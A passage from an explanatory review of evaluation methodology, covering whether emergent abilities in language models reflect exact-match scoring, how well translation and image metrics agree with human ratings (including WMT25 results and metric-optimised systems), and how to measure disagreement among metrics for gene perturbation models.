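| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
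| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Suppose each answer has ten tokens, a model is equally likely to get each token right, and its errors are independent. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three errors per answer on average but raises exact match by only about 11 points. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors per answer but raises exact match by about 80 points.

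To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues use the common finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*, with constants *c* > 0 and α < 0, then

$$p = \exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big), \qquad P(\text{exact match}) = \exp\!\big(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\big)$$

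Both formulas are continuous, but on the usual graph, with model size on a logarithmic axis, the exact-match score for a long answer stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

The addition scores fit this explanation quite well. If each answer had three tokens, exact-match scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to *p* of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. For each tenfold increase in model size, exact match rose about three times as fast between the second and third models as between the first and second, while the implied *p* rose slightly more slowly between the second and third than between the first and second.

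That calculation assumes that token errors are independent and that *p* is the same for every token and every question. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is true. In arithmetic, for example, one forgotten carry can spoil several digits. When errors cluster like this, exact match is higher than the formula predicts. If a model gets all ten tokens right on 90% of questions and all ten wrong on the rest, its *p* is 0.90 and its exact match is also 0.90, rather than the 0.35 the formula predicts. Exact match always equals *p* for a model like this, so it can't turn a steady improvement into a jump. A model that makes exactly one mistake in every ten-token answer also has a *p* of 0.90, but its exact match is zero.

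The formula also fails when questions vary in difficulty. If *p* is 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.81 on the other half, the average *p* is 0.90, but exact match is 0.51. So researchers can't reliably infer *p* from an exact-match score. The formula shows that steady improvement could have produced a jump, but researchers have to score the outputs another way to find out whether it did.

### Three tests of the explanation

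Schaeffer and colleagues used two metrics to score arithmetic by four models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Under this metric the improvement looked gradual.

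When they added more test questions, even the smallest models got more answers exactly right than chance would predict, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as *p* to the power *L* predicts. Some of the earlier zeros therefore occurred because the tests were small, since a test of 100 questions can't record a success rate between 0% and 1%.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) are not persuaded in their survey of the field, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They point out that the edit-distance curves are still irregular, and that the graph with the extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. They are right that exact match still rose a great deal, but the prediction was that small models would score above zero and follow the formula, and a logarithmic axis is a reasonable way to check that.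 The small number of models is a bigger weakness. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so we can't tell from the data what happens between them.

The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. For each combination of task, metric and model family, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the difference between the best and worst scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next. A high value suggests a jump. At most 5 of the 39 metrics produced any high values. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under one of two metrics: exact match, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

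The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems unless those two metrics account for a much smaller share of all BIG-Bench results. If researchers scored nearly every task with one of them, nearly every jump would appear under one of them whatever the cause. The count of 5 metrics depends on a cutoff, which Berti and colleagues report as a value of 100. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call that a jump, but its value is only 8.5, well below the cutoff.

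A more direct comparison changed only the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, had jumped under a metric called multiple-choice grade. When they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

The third test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" was an attempt to create jumps in image-processing models, where nobody had reported any. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly for some cutoffs. They got similar results with handwritten characters by giving a point only when a network classified every image in a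 group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how often this happened in the published cases.

The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Schaeffer went further and said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments support the paper's narrower claim better than they support Schaeffer's statement.

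### Thresholds under continuous metrics

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was no better than chance. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent at about the model size where accuracy rose sharply. They then rescored three written tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.

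Giving partial credit doesn't guarantee that a metric changes smoothly. BLEU, one of the metrics they used, multiplies the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a three-word answer identical to the reference can score zero, because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. Their objection therefore applies to part of this evidence, but it doesn't explain the bend in the loss.

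Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 datasets. They plotted scores against pre-training loss, the average loss on the general text that the models learn from, rather than against model size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of the maths benchmark GSM8K), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. All three model sizes followed the same curve.

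Du and colleagues also scored the two exams with two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave the right option and the Brier score. The probability of the right option began to improve at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score was already improving before that threshold, which at first seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues.

But that early improvement did not come from learning to answer the questions. Imagine a model that always gives option A a probability of 1, whatever the question. On a four-option exam where each letter is right equally often, it has a Brier score of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores

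$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times (0 - 0.25)^2 = 0.75$$

The second model has half the error of the first, though neither picks the right answer more often than chance. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing, and their models didn't beat it until the loss reached the threshold. A continuous metric can show smooth progress on a task when the model has only become less overconfident. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this on three multiple-choice tasks, where the model's loss fell on both right and wrong options, and the two losses diverged only at the model size where accuracy rose.

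MMLU accuracy stayed near 25% until the loss fell below 2.2, then climbed gradually. This is good evidence that some abilities have a threshold, but weaker evidence for a sudden leap. The flat part of the curve is unlikely to be the result of a small test, because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions and the random error in an accuracy near 25% is therefore less than a percentage point either way. The value 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other models.

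### One training run per size

A curve can also jump by chance. Training begins from random weights and uses the data in a random order, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned a general method and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump or a fairly smooth rise, depending on which group each model fell into.

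Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens. This metric is continuous, but as with exact match, one bad token can ruin an answer's score. The models still formed two groups, so exact match alone did not create them. Success did seem to become possible abruptly, once a model had at least three layers or, in another series, a certain minimum width.

Zhao and colleagues also found two groups among larger models on MMLU. To avoid the cost of training from scratch, they took a model with half a billion parameters, randomised its final layers 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions in the mixture, the copies split into two groups by both accuracy and loss. One group had an accuracy near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because those copies had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice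 format. Much of the difference between the groups was therefore in how well they followed the format, but a researcher who looked only at the MMLU scores could easily mistake it for a difference in knowledge.

### Several measures that change together

If a jump comes from the form of one metric, unrelated metrics shouldn't jump at the same time. Hong and Hong (*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2025) looked for simultaneous jumps while training a very small model, with 3.6 million parameters, to write like Shakespeare one character at a time. Over five training runs, the loss fell smoothly. But in roughly the same stretch of training, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply, and correct words became more regularly spaced in the text.

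These measures are not fully independent, because they all start by sorting the model's output into correct and incorrect words. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right. This is exact match applied to single words, so the formula from earlier could explain part of the change. The study also covers only one small body of text and follows a single model size through training, whereas the original claim was about models of different sizes.

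Other work from 2025, summarised by Berti and colleagues, gives mixed evidence on sudden jumps. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found sharp transitions in how well models learned the biographies, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies increased. The transitions appeared in the validation loss, which has no all-or-nothing rule, so this is stronger evidence than word counts. Sun and Wang, however, analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Their result applies to the average model, but if different model families jump at different sizes, pooling them would hide the jumps.

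The metric therefore explains some of the reported jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of interpretability research, reaches the same conclusion and says that researchers still can't reliably tell which changes in behaviour come from a real change in a model's internal workings. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that performance curves could ever settle the question. They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence means that a new and simpler description of a system becomes possible, as when a fluid can be described by its pressure and flow instead of the motions of its molecules. Such a change can be gradual, and a sudden rise in accuracy doesn't show that it has happened.

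### When all-or-nothing is the right rule

A continuous metric is not always the right choice. A program in which 95% of the tokens are right may not run at all, which makes it useless to someone who needs a working program. Token edit distance can similarly understate an error in arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

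The right metric depends on the claim. Exact match can be the best evidence that models became useful for a task within a narrow range of sizes. In the table above, a model whose per-token accuracy improves from 0.80 to 0.95 goes from failing nine times in ten to succeeding more often than not. That change matters to users even if the underlying improvement was steady. But exact match is poor evidence that the model itself changed abruptly, because steady improvement can produce the same curve.

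Before claiming that an improvement was unpredictable, researchers need to try to predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for this purpose because they show progress that exact match hides. But to forecast useful performance, researchers also have to convert the continuous score back into exact match, and that conversion depends on how errors cluster. Wei and colleagues saw the loss improve in small models but couldn't tell from it when accuracy would rise sharply.

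### Checks for a claim of sudden change

Anyone who reports a jump should score the same outputs under several rules, including at least one all-or-nothing rule and one continuous rule. The graph should mark the score that guessing would get under each rule, such as a Brier score of 0.75 for giving four options equal probability. If the jump appears only under exact match, the paper should claim a jump in fully correct answers, not a sudden change in the model.

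The test also needs enough questions to detect rare successes. A model with a *p* of 0.60 on ten-token answers succeeds about six times in a thousand. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero more than half the time. The test would need about 500 questions for a 95% chance of at least one success, or about 3,000 if *p* were 0.50. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues analysed had only 32 questions.

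Testing more model sizes near the apparent jump would show how steep it is, and several training runs at each size would show whether it was due to chance. A claim of a sudden jump shouldn't require a literal discontinuity. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, points out that in physics true discontinuities exist only in infinitely large systems.

Finally, researchers should plot easy and hard questions separately. Berti and colleagues describe how opposite trends in the two groups can cancel out and make performance look stagnant. Suppose four models of increasing size get these scores (the numbers are invented):

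| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 30% | 40% | 35% | 80% |
| Hard questions | 30% | 20% | 25% | 60% |
| Average, with equal numbers of each | 30% | 30% | 30% | 70% |

The average stays flat until the largest model, although performance on both easy and hard questions was changing throughout. Researchers should decide which questions are hard before they see these models' results, for example by asking people to rate them. If they sort the questions by how the models did, random variation alone can produce groups with opposite trends.

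## Checking automatic metrics against human judgement

When a task has many good outputs, such as translating a sentence or generating a realistic picture of a bedroom, a program can't simply check a model's output against a key, as it can for a school maths problem with one right answer. Researchers therefore have to test a metric for such a task before relying on it. The usual test is to have people rate some outputs, score the same outputs with the metric, and measure how far the two agree. Machine translation researchers have run such tests for many years.

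### How translation metrics work

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, compares a translation with a reference, usually the work of a professional translator. Its formula multiplies the matching shares of one- to four-word sequences (*p*₁ to *p*₄) and takes the fourth root:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of translations shorter than the reference. Without it, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to be correct.

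Suppose the reference translation is "The committee rejected the plan on Monday". The translation "The committee rejected the plan on Tuesday" gets the day wrong but matches 6 of 7 words, 5 of 6 two-word sequences, 4 of 5 three-word sequences and 3 of 4 four-word sequences, so its BLEU is 0.81. "On Monday the panel turned down the proposal" means the same as the reference but shares no three-word sequence with it, so its BLEU is 0. In practice researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which makes zeros rare, but good paraphrases still lose points. The related metric chrF counts sequences of characters, so it gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending.

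Learned metrics predict the score a person would give. COMET uses a multilingual language model to turn the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and a second network computes a quality score from them. Its developers trained the 2022 version on human ratings from earlier translation competitions. The 2025 version of MetricX adapts a language model with 12 billion parameters to the same task, using ratings from 2015 to 2023. A learned metric can treat "turned down" and "rejected" as equivalent, but it may be unreliable for languages or kinds of text missing from its training data. Researchers can also ask a general-purpose language model to grade a translation, with or without a reference.

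### Agreement on systems and on single sentences

A metric may agree with people about which system is better overall, about which translation of a particular sentence is better, or both. Pairwise accuracy can measure either. For system-level agreement, researchers average each system's scores over the test set, go through every pair of systems, and count how often the metric and the human raters pick the same winner. For sentence-level agreement they do this with pairs of translations of the same sentence. (If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.)

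In this invented example, each number is system P's score minus system Q's:

| Sentence | Human raters | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | +1 | −2 |
| 3 | +10 | +1 | −2 |
| 4 | +10 | +1 | +20 |
| 5 | −20 | −10 | +6 |
| Average | +4 | −1.2 | +4 |
| Sentences with the right winner | | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Right system ahead | | No | Yes |

Metric 1 gives the better translation a higher score every time, but it penalizes P's one failure too heavily and so ranks the systems wrongly. Metric 2 is wrong about four sentences out of five, but it ranks the systems correctly because its errors happen to cancel out.

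Random errors usually cancel over hundreds of sentences, so a metric that is mediocre at scoring individual sentences can still rank systems well. Errors that always favour the same system don't cancel, however long the test set. If a metric gives one of two systems two extra points on every sentence, this will seldom change the winner on a single sentence, where translations often differ by 10 or 20 points. But it will reverse the ranking of the systems if the favoured one's true average is one point lower.

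### What WMT25 found

WMT is an annual conference that runs competitions in machine translation and in the metrics used to evaluate it. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 48 metrics on 16 language pairs. Human raters scored the output of about 20 translation systems for each pair. The organisers had chosen difficult texts and split them into passages of around 100 words, so the lower level of comparison is the passage. For 14 pairs, raters marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. For the other two, they only marked errors, and a formula generally took off one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

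For systems, Lavie and colleagues used a soft version of pairwise accuracy. It compares the strength of the statistical evidence that one system beats another in the human scores and in the metric's scores. A metric therefore loses little for reversing two systems that people could hardly tell apart. For passages, they used pairwise accuracy with credit for predicting ties correctly. These are some of the averages over the 14 language pairs with references:

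| Metric | How it works | Systems | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | General language model, no reference | **0.849** | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with instructions for grading | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | General language model, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of word meanings to the reference | 0.791 | **0.558** |
| chrF | Matching character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
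| BLEU | Matching word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned from human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Learned from human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-src | Sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Sentinel-src, in the last row, is a check on the others. It doesn't use the translation as input, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score, and it ranks systems about as well as chance. Its 0.193 on passages is presumably the share of pairs that the human raters scored as ties.

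Of the 45 metrics that covered all 14 of these language pairs, GPT-4.1 had the highest average for ranking systems, yet it was worse than BLEU at choosing between two translations of a passage. The gap between the two tasks was even larger for Claude 4. More surprisingly, old metrics based on matching beat COMET and MetricX at both tasks, although learned metrics like these had done better in recent years. Lavie and colleagues suggest that harder texts, longer and fewer passages, and a wider range of languages could all have contributed, but they don't have a full explanation.

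One study found that two systems must differ by about 3.0 BLEU points (on a scale of 0 to 100) for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. But a lead of only 0.87 points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant in BLEU. A paper can therefore report a statistically significant gain of one BLEU point that human raters would not confirm.

Results varied a good deal between languages, partly because the references differed in quality. In five language pairs, raters put the professional translation alone in first place, and in three others they ranked it somewhere in the middle. In those three, agreement with people was about 0.15 lower for BLEU and chrF, but higher for some language models that used no reference. Three language pairs are very few, and they differ in other ways too, but the result makes sense because a metric that rewards similarity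 to a poor translation will give misleading scores.

Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics could identify disastrous translations, those with a human score below 10. For Serbian, a second human rater found them with an F1 of 86%, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 17% for chrF. For Russian, the second rater's F1 was only 13%, about the same as the metrics'. The metrics' scores are slightly inflated because each metric used the cutoff that worked best on the same data. The 2026 round of the competition focuses on whether metrics can evaluate translations in context (WMT, 2026).

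### Languages with fewer resources

A metric that works for German may fail for a language that barely appeared in its training data. Two studies from 2026 tried to check this, which takes raters who can be hard to find.

De Gibert and de Gibert (2026), in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, compared three systems on 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto. One rater per direction, who was also an author of the paper, picked the best and worst of the three translations. The pairwise accuracy of four metrics on single sentences was:

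| | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| chrF++ | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| COMET | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Here the learned metrics did better than the matching ones, the opposite of the WMT25 result, although neither learned metric had been trained on ratings of Esperanto translations. Each column is based on roughly 300 comparisons, so the standard error would be about three points even if all of them were independent. MetricX's lead over BLEU for translation into Esperanto is probably real, at least for this one rater, but the differences in the other column could easily be due to chance. De Gibert and de Gibert had chosen chrF++ (a variant of chrF) as their main metric partly because of the WMT25 findings, but COMET and MetricX then agreed better with their own ratings. The best metric may therefore depend on the languages and texts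 being translated.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compared human ratings with automatic metrics for two West African languages. Three raters per language scored 50 sentences from each of three systems on a scale from 1 to 5. For Hausa, the raters preferred GPT-4o Mini (4.46) to Claude Sonnet 4 (4.19) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (3.37), but Claude scored highest on every automatic metric. For Fongbe, Gemini had the highest human and BLEU scores, but its human score was only 2.20, and the raters gave the other two systems about 1.

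Adjovi and colleagues conclude that agreement between metrics and people was perfect for Fongbe (a Spearman correlation of 1.0) and weak for Hausa (0.5). Three systems are too few to support that contrast. They can be ranked in only six ways, so a metric that ranked them at random would match the human order one time in six and reach a correlation of 0.5 or better half the time. No exact test on three systems can give a p-value below 0.05, yet the paper marks the Fongbe result as significant at that level. The Fongbe figure also doesn't match the rankings in the paper, where the systems ranked second and third by BLEU are swapped in the human ranking. That swap makes the correlation 0.5, the same as for Hausa.

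The paper's evidence against COMET in Fongbe is more persuasive. COMET gave its highest score to a fourth system, Qwen2.5-7B, whose BLEU of 0.53 out of 100 was so low that Adjovi and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate its translations. The language model inside COMET had no Fongbe in its training data. But BLEU is hardly a safe alternative, because many of the reference translations were bad, including one "Fongbe" reference that was actually Chinese in Latin letters.

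### When the metric becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A metric's score can be treated as the true quality of a translation plus an error. A system that writes 100 candidate translations and keeps the one with the highest COMET score tends to keep one that is good but also overrated by COMET. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average half of the gain in score is error. Training a system to raise its COMET score has a similar effect. In both cases the final score partly measures how well the system has exploited COMET's mistakes, so it is no longer independent evidence of quality.

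WMT25 is an unusually good case for comparing automatic metrics with human judgement, because its organisers published an automatic ranking first and a human one later. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) averaged five metrics for most languages, including a version of COMET, a version of MetricX, and two language models acting as judges. They warned that this ranking might favour systems that had used such metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations, and said that human ratings would replace it.

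*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives the official ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. Its developers had trained it using a larger version of one of the five metrics as a reward, along with a language-model judge that used the same method as two of the others. Human raters put it first among the systems in only one of those 15 pairs, Korean, and its median position across the 15 was fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the automatic ranking had put first only for Bhojpuri, finished in the leading group for 14 of the 16 pairs.

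The sharpest reversals came in translation from English to Egyptian Arabic. Positions here are among the 18 systems that people rated:

| System | Automatic position | Human position | Human score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 13 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2 | 17 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 15 | 2 | 74.0 |

Optimising for metrics is probably not the main cause of the disagreements over Egyptian Arabic. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, and most of the metrics could not check which variety the task called for. The judges could, because their instructions named the target language. One of them, GPT-4.1, gave Command A 80.0 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, but the average of the five metrics hid this disagreement.

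Japanese is a clearer example. Shy-hunyuan-MT fell from first to seventh, and In2x from second to twelfth. In2x used Minimum Bayes Risk decoding, which typically picks the candidate translation that a metric scores highest against the other candidates. Algharb and Wenyiil also used this method, but raters placed them second and fourth, so it doesn't always lead to a fall.

Lavie and colleagues tested the effect more directly by removing the translation systems that might have optimised for metrics. COMET-22's system-level agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770, matching BLEU, and MetricX-25's rose from 0.711 to 0.756. BLEU, chrF and GPT-4.1 barely changed. Much of the reason the learned metrics ranked systems poorly therefore seems to be that some systems had optimised for them or for similar metrics. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric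 used in its training.

Training on a metric can still produce a better system, but the improvement has to be measured some other way. Shy-hunyuan-MT has only 7 billion parameters, and raters put it ahead of the other small open systems for 10 language pairs.

### Judging generated images

The standard metric for image generators has long been the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It measures how far a whole set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so it can't score a single picture. The calculation has four steps:

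1. Take a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones, usually 50,000 of each.
2. Run every image through Inception-V3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Keep the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a category.
3. For each set, compute the average of those numbers (μ) and their covariance matrix (Σ), which records how much they vary and how they vary together.
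4. Compute the distance between the real set *r* and the generated set *g*:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower distance is better. If the network produced one number per image instead of 2,048, the formula would reduce to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated images had 1 for both, the distance would be 1 + 1 = 2. The standard deviation term penalises a generator that makes the same convincing picture over and over.

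FID depends heavily on which image features Inception-V3 detects. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected images from a large generated pool so that Inception-V3 predicted each category as often as it did for real images. FID fell substantially, although the selected images came from the same generator and looked no better. The paper also describes a case where this could happen by accident. A generator that used an ImageNet-trained network during training reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2, but people judged its images to be worse.

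Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 metrics with human judgement. They collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants, who looked at one image at a time and said whether it was real or generated. The generated images came from 41 generators trained on four datasets. A generator's score was its human error rate, the share of images that people classified wrongly.

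None of the metrics, as then used, correlated strongly with the human error rate. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, fooled people more often than other kinds of generator on three of the four datasets, yet FID often ranked them below generative adversarial networks, an older kind. The participants judged only realism, so FID could have been penalising diffusion models for a lack of variety, but Stein and colleagues checked this and found that it did not explain the disagreement.

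The problem was largely due to Inception-V3. In photographs of faces, the parts that most affected FID were usually outside the face. Stein and colleagues kept the distance formula but replaced the network with DINOv2, which had learned from a large collection of images without category labels. The resulting rankings agreed much better with human judgement. They had compared several replacement networks using the same human ratings, so the choice of DINOv2 needs to be confirmed with new generators and new raters.

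These results concern generators from 2023 and earlier, most of which made images of 256 by 256 pixels. FID was still a common metric in research papers in 2025, sometimes reported alongside the DINOv2 version. Public leaderboards for text-to-image systems often rely instead on people's votes between two images.

### How good a standard are human ratings?

When human ratings are the standard for judging a metric, it matters how well the raters agree. Kocmi and colleagues had all the WMT25 raters for each language score the same set of translations. The average correlation between two raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, 0.28 for Japanese, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. Agreement was probably so high for Egyptian Arabic because many translations were plainly in the wrong variety of Arabic. Where most translations are good, as in Chinese, there are fewer clear differences in quality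 for raters to agree on. A ranking of systems can be sound even when single ratings are unreliable, because averaging about 400 ratings per system removes much of the random disagreement, though it doesn't remove any bias the raters share.

The Serbian ratings show how such biases can arise. A translation researcher rechecked 40 documents and found that the original raters had left non-existent words unmarked and had marked some correct passages as errors. When a system used the Latin alphabet instead of the required Cyrillic, raters sometimes marked every word as wrong, and their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. The researcher's own scores kept Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top but suggested that the official ranking had overrated two systems and underrated another, although these scores are also one person's opinion on a small sample.

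The instructions to raters also affect the ranking. Raters who only mark errors record little about style, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that this is one reason literary texts received the highest scores. In the Serbian re-check, the researcher also marked phrases that were exceptionally natural. GemTrans, a system from the middle of the official ranking, had the largest share of these, more than the professional translation, but it also had a fairly high number of errors. A publisher of novels might reasonably rank it higher than a publisher of instruction manuals would.

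Then there is the cost. The Japanese evaluation took 7,182 ratings at an average of 89 seconds each, or about 180 hours of work for one language pair. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose using metrics to make human ratings go further instead of replacing them. People rate some passages, the metric scores all of them, and the estimate of system A's lead over system B is

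$$\text{lead} = h_{\text{rated}} - \lambda\,(m_{\text{rated}} - m_{\text{unrated}})$$

where *h* is A's average lead in the human scores, *m* is its average lead according to the metric, and λ is a weight that depends on how closely the two go together. Suppose that A leads by 2 points in the human scores. The metric gives it a lead of 6 on the rated passages but only 4 on the thousands of unrated ones, which suggests that the rated passages happened to suit A. With λ at 0.5, the estimate becomes 2 − 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1.

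If the metric overrates A by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels in the subtraction, so the method works even for a system that trained on the metric. This requires the rated passages to be a random sample. WMT25's were not, because its organisers had people rate the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most. The method also can't correct the raters' biases, since it estimates how they would have rated the remaining passages.

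When there are many more unrated passages than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation, across single passages, between one system's lead over another in human ratings and its lead in metric scores. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of the ratings, and one of 0.3 saves only 9%.

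## Measuring how far metrics disagree and finding the cause

Human ratings can help researchers choose between translation metrics, but in many fields people can't judge a model's output by looking at it. Predicted patterns of gene activity are one example. Biologists who model these patterns have a dozen reasonable metrics, which often rank the models differently. They can still measure how much the rankings differ, check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce, and look for the cause.

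### The disagreement table

In a gene perturbation experiment, biologists switch off a gene in living cells or increase its activity, then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Testing every gene and every combination would cost too much, so they train models to predict the responses to perturbations nobody has tried. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi et al., 2026) scored eight methods on six datasets with four metrics. Mean squared error (MSE) and Pearson correlation compare the predicted changes with the measured ones. Precision and Overlap compare the genes that changed most with those the model predicted would change most.

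These are the methods' ranks by their average scores, with 1 the best:

| Method | MSE | Pearson | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, known gene functions | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random forest, pretrained features | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of all training responses | 3 | 3 | 4= | 3 |
| Ridge regression, pretrained features | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Bilinear regression | 5 | 4 | 4= | 6 |
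| GEARS (neural network) | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Average unperturbed cell | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| LPM (neural network) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Computing Kendall's tau for each pair of columns gives the disagreement table:

| | Pearson | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Pearson | | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Precision | | | 0.69 |

Pearson, Precision and Overlap tend to agree with one another, and MSE agrees with them somewhat less. A method that wins on the first three therefore has less support than if it had won on three independent metrics. Panagopoulos and colleagues use a different grouping, which the metrics' names also suggest. They pair MSE with Pearson as measures of numerical accuracy, and Precision with Overlap as measures of detection.

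Part of the difference may come from averaging scores before ranking. Squared errors tend to be largest in the datasets with the largest responses, so those datasets influence the average most. Ranking the methods within each dataset first is safer. When Panagopoulos and colleagues did this, the average tau between MSE and Pearson was 0.77 (using the 50 most affected genes).

Because tau counts every pair equally, a high value can hide a disagreement about which system is best. With six systems, swapping only the top two changes the winner but leaves tau at 0.87. If two metrics instead agree on the winner but rank the other five systems in opposite orders, tau is −0.33. A paper about the best system should therefore also report how each metric's winner ranks under the other metrics. Here the winner by MSE comes second on every other metric, while the system that wins on those metrics comes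 fourth by MSE, behind a baseline that predicts the same average response for every gene.

### Which reversals exceed noise

Suppose system A leads on one metric and system B on another. To find out whether both leads are real, researchers can use a paired bootstrap:

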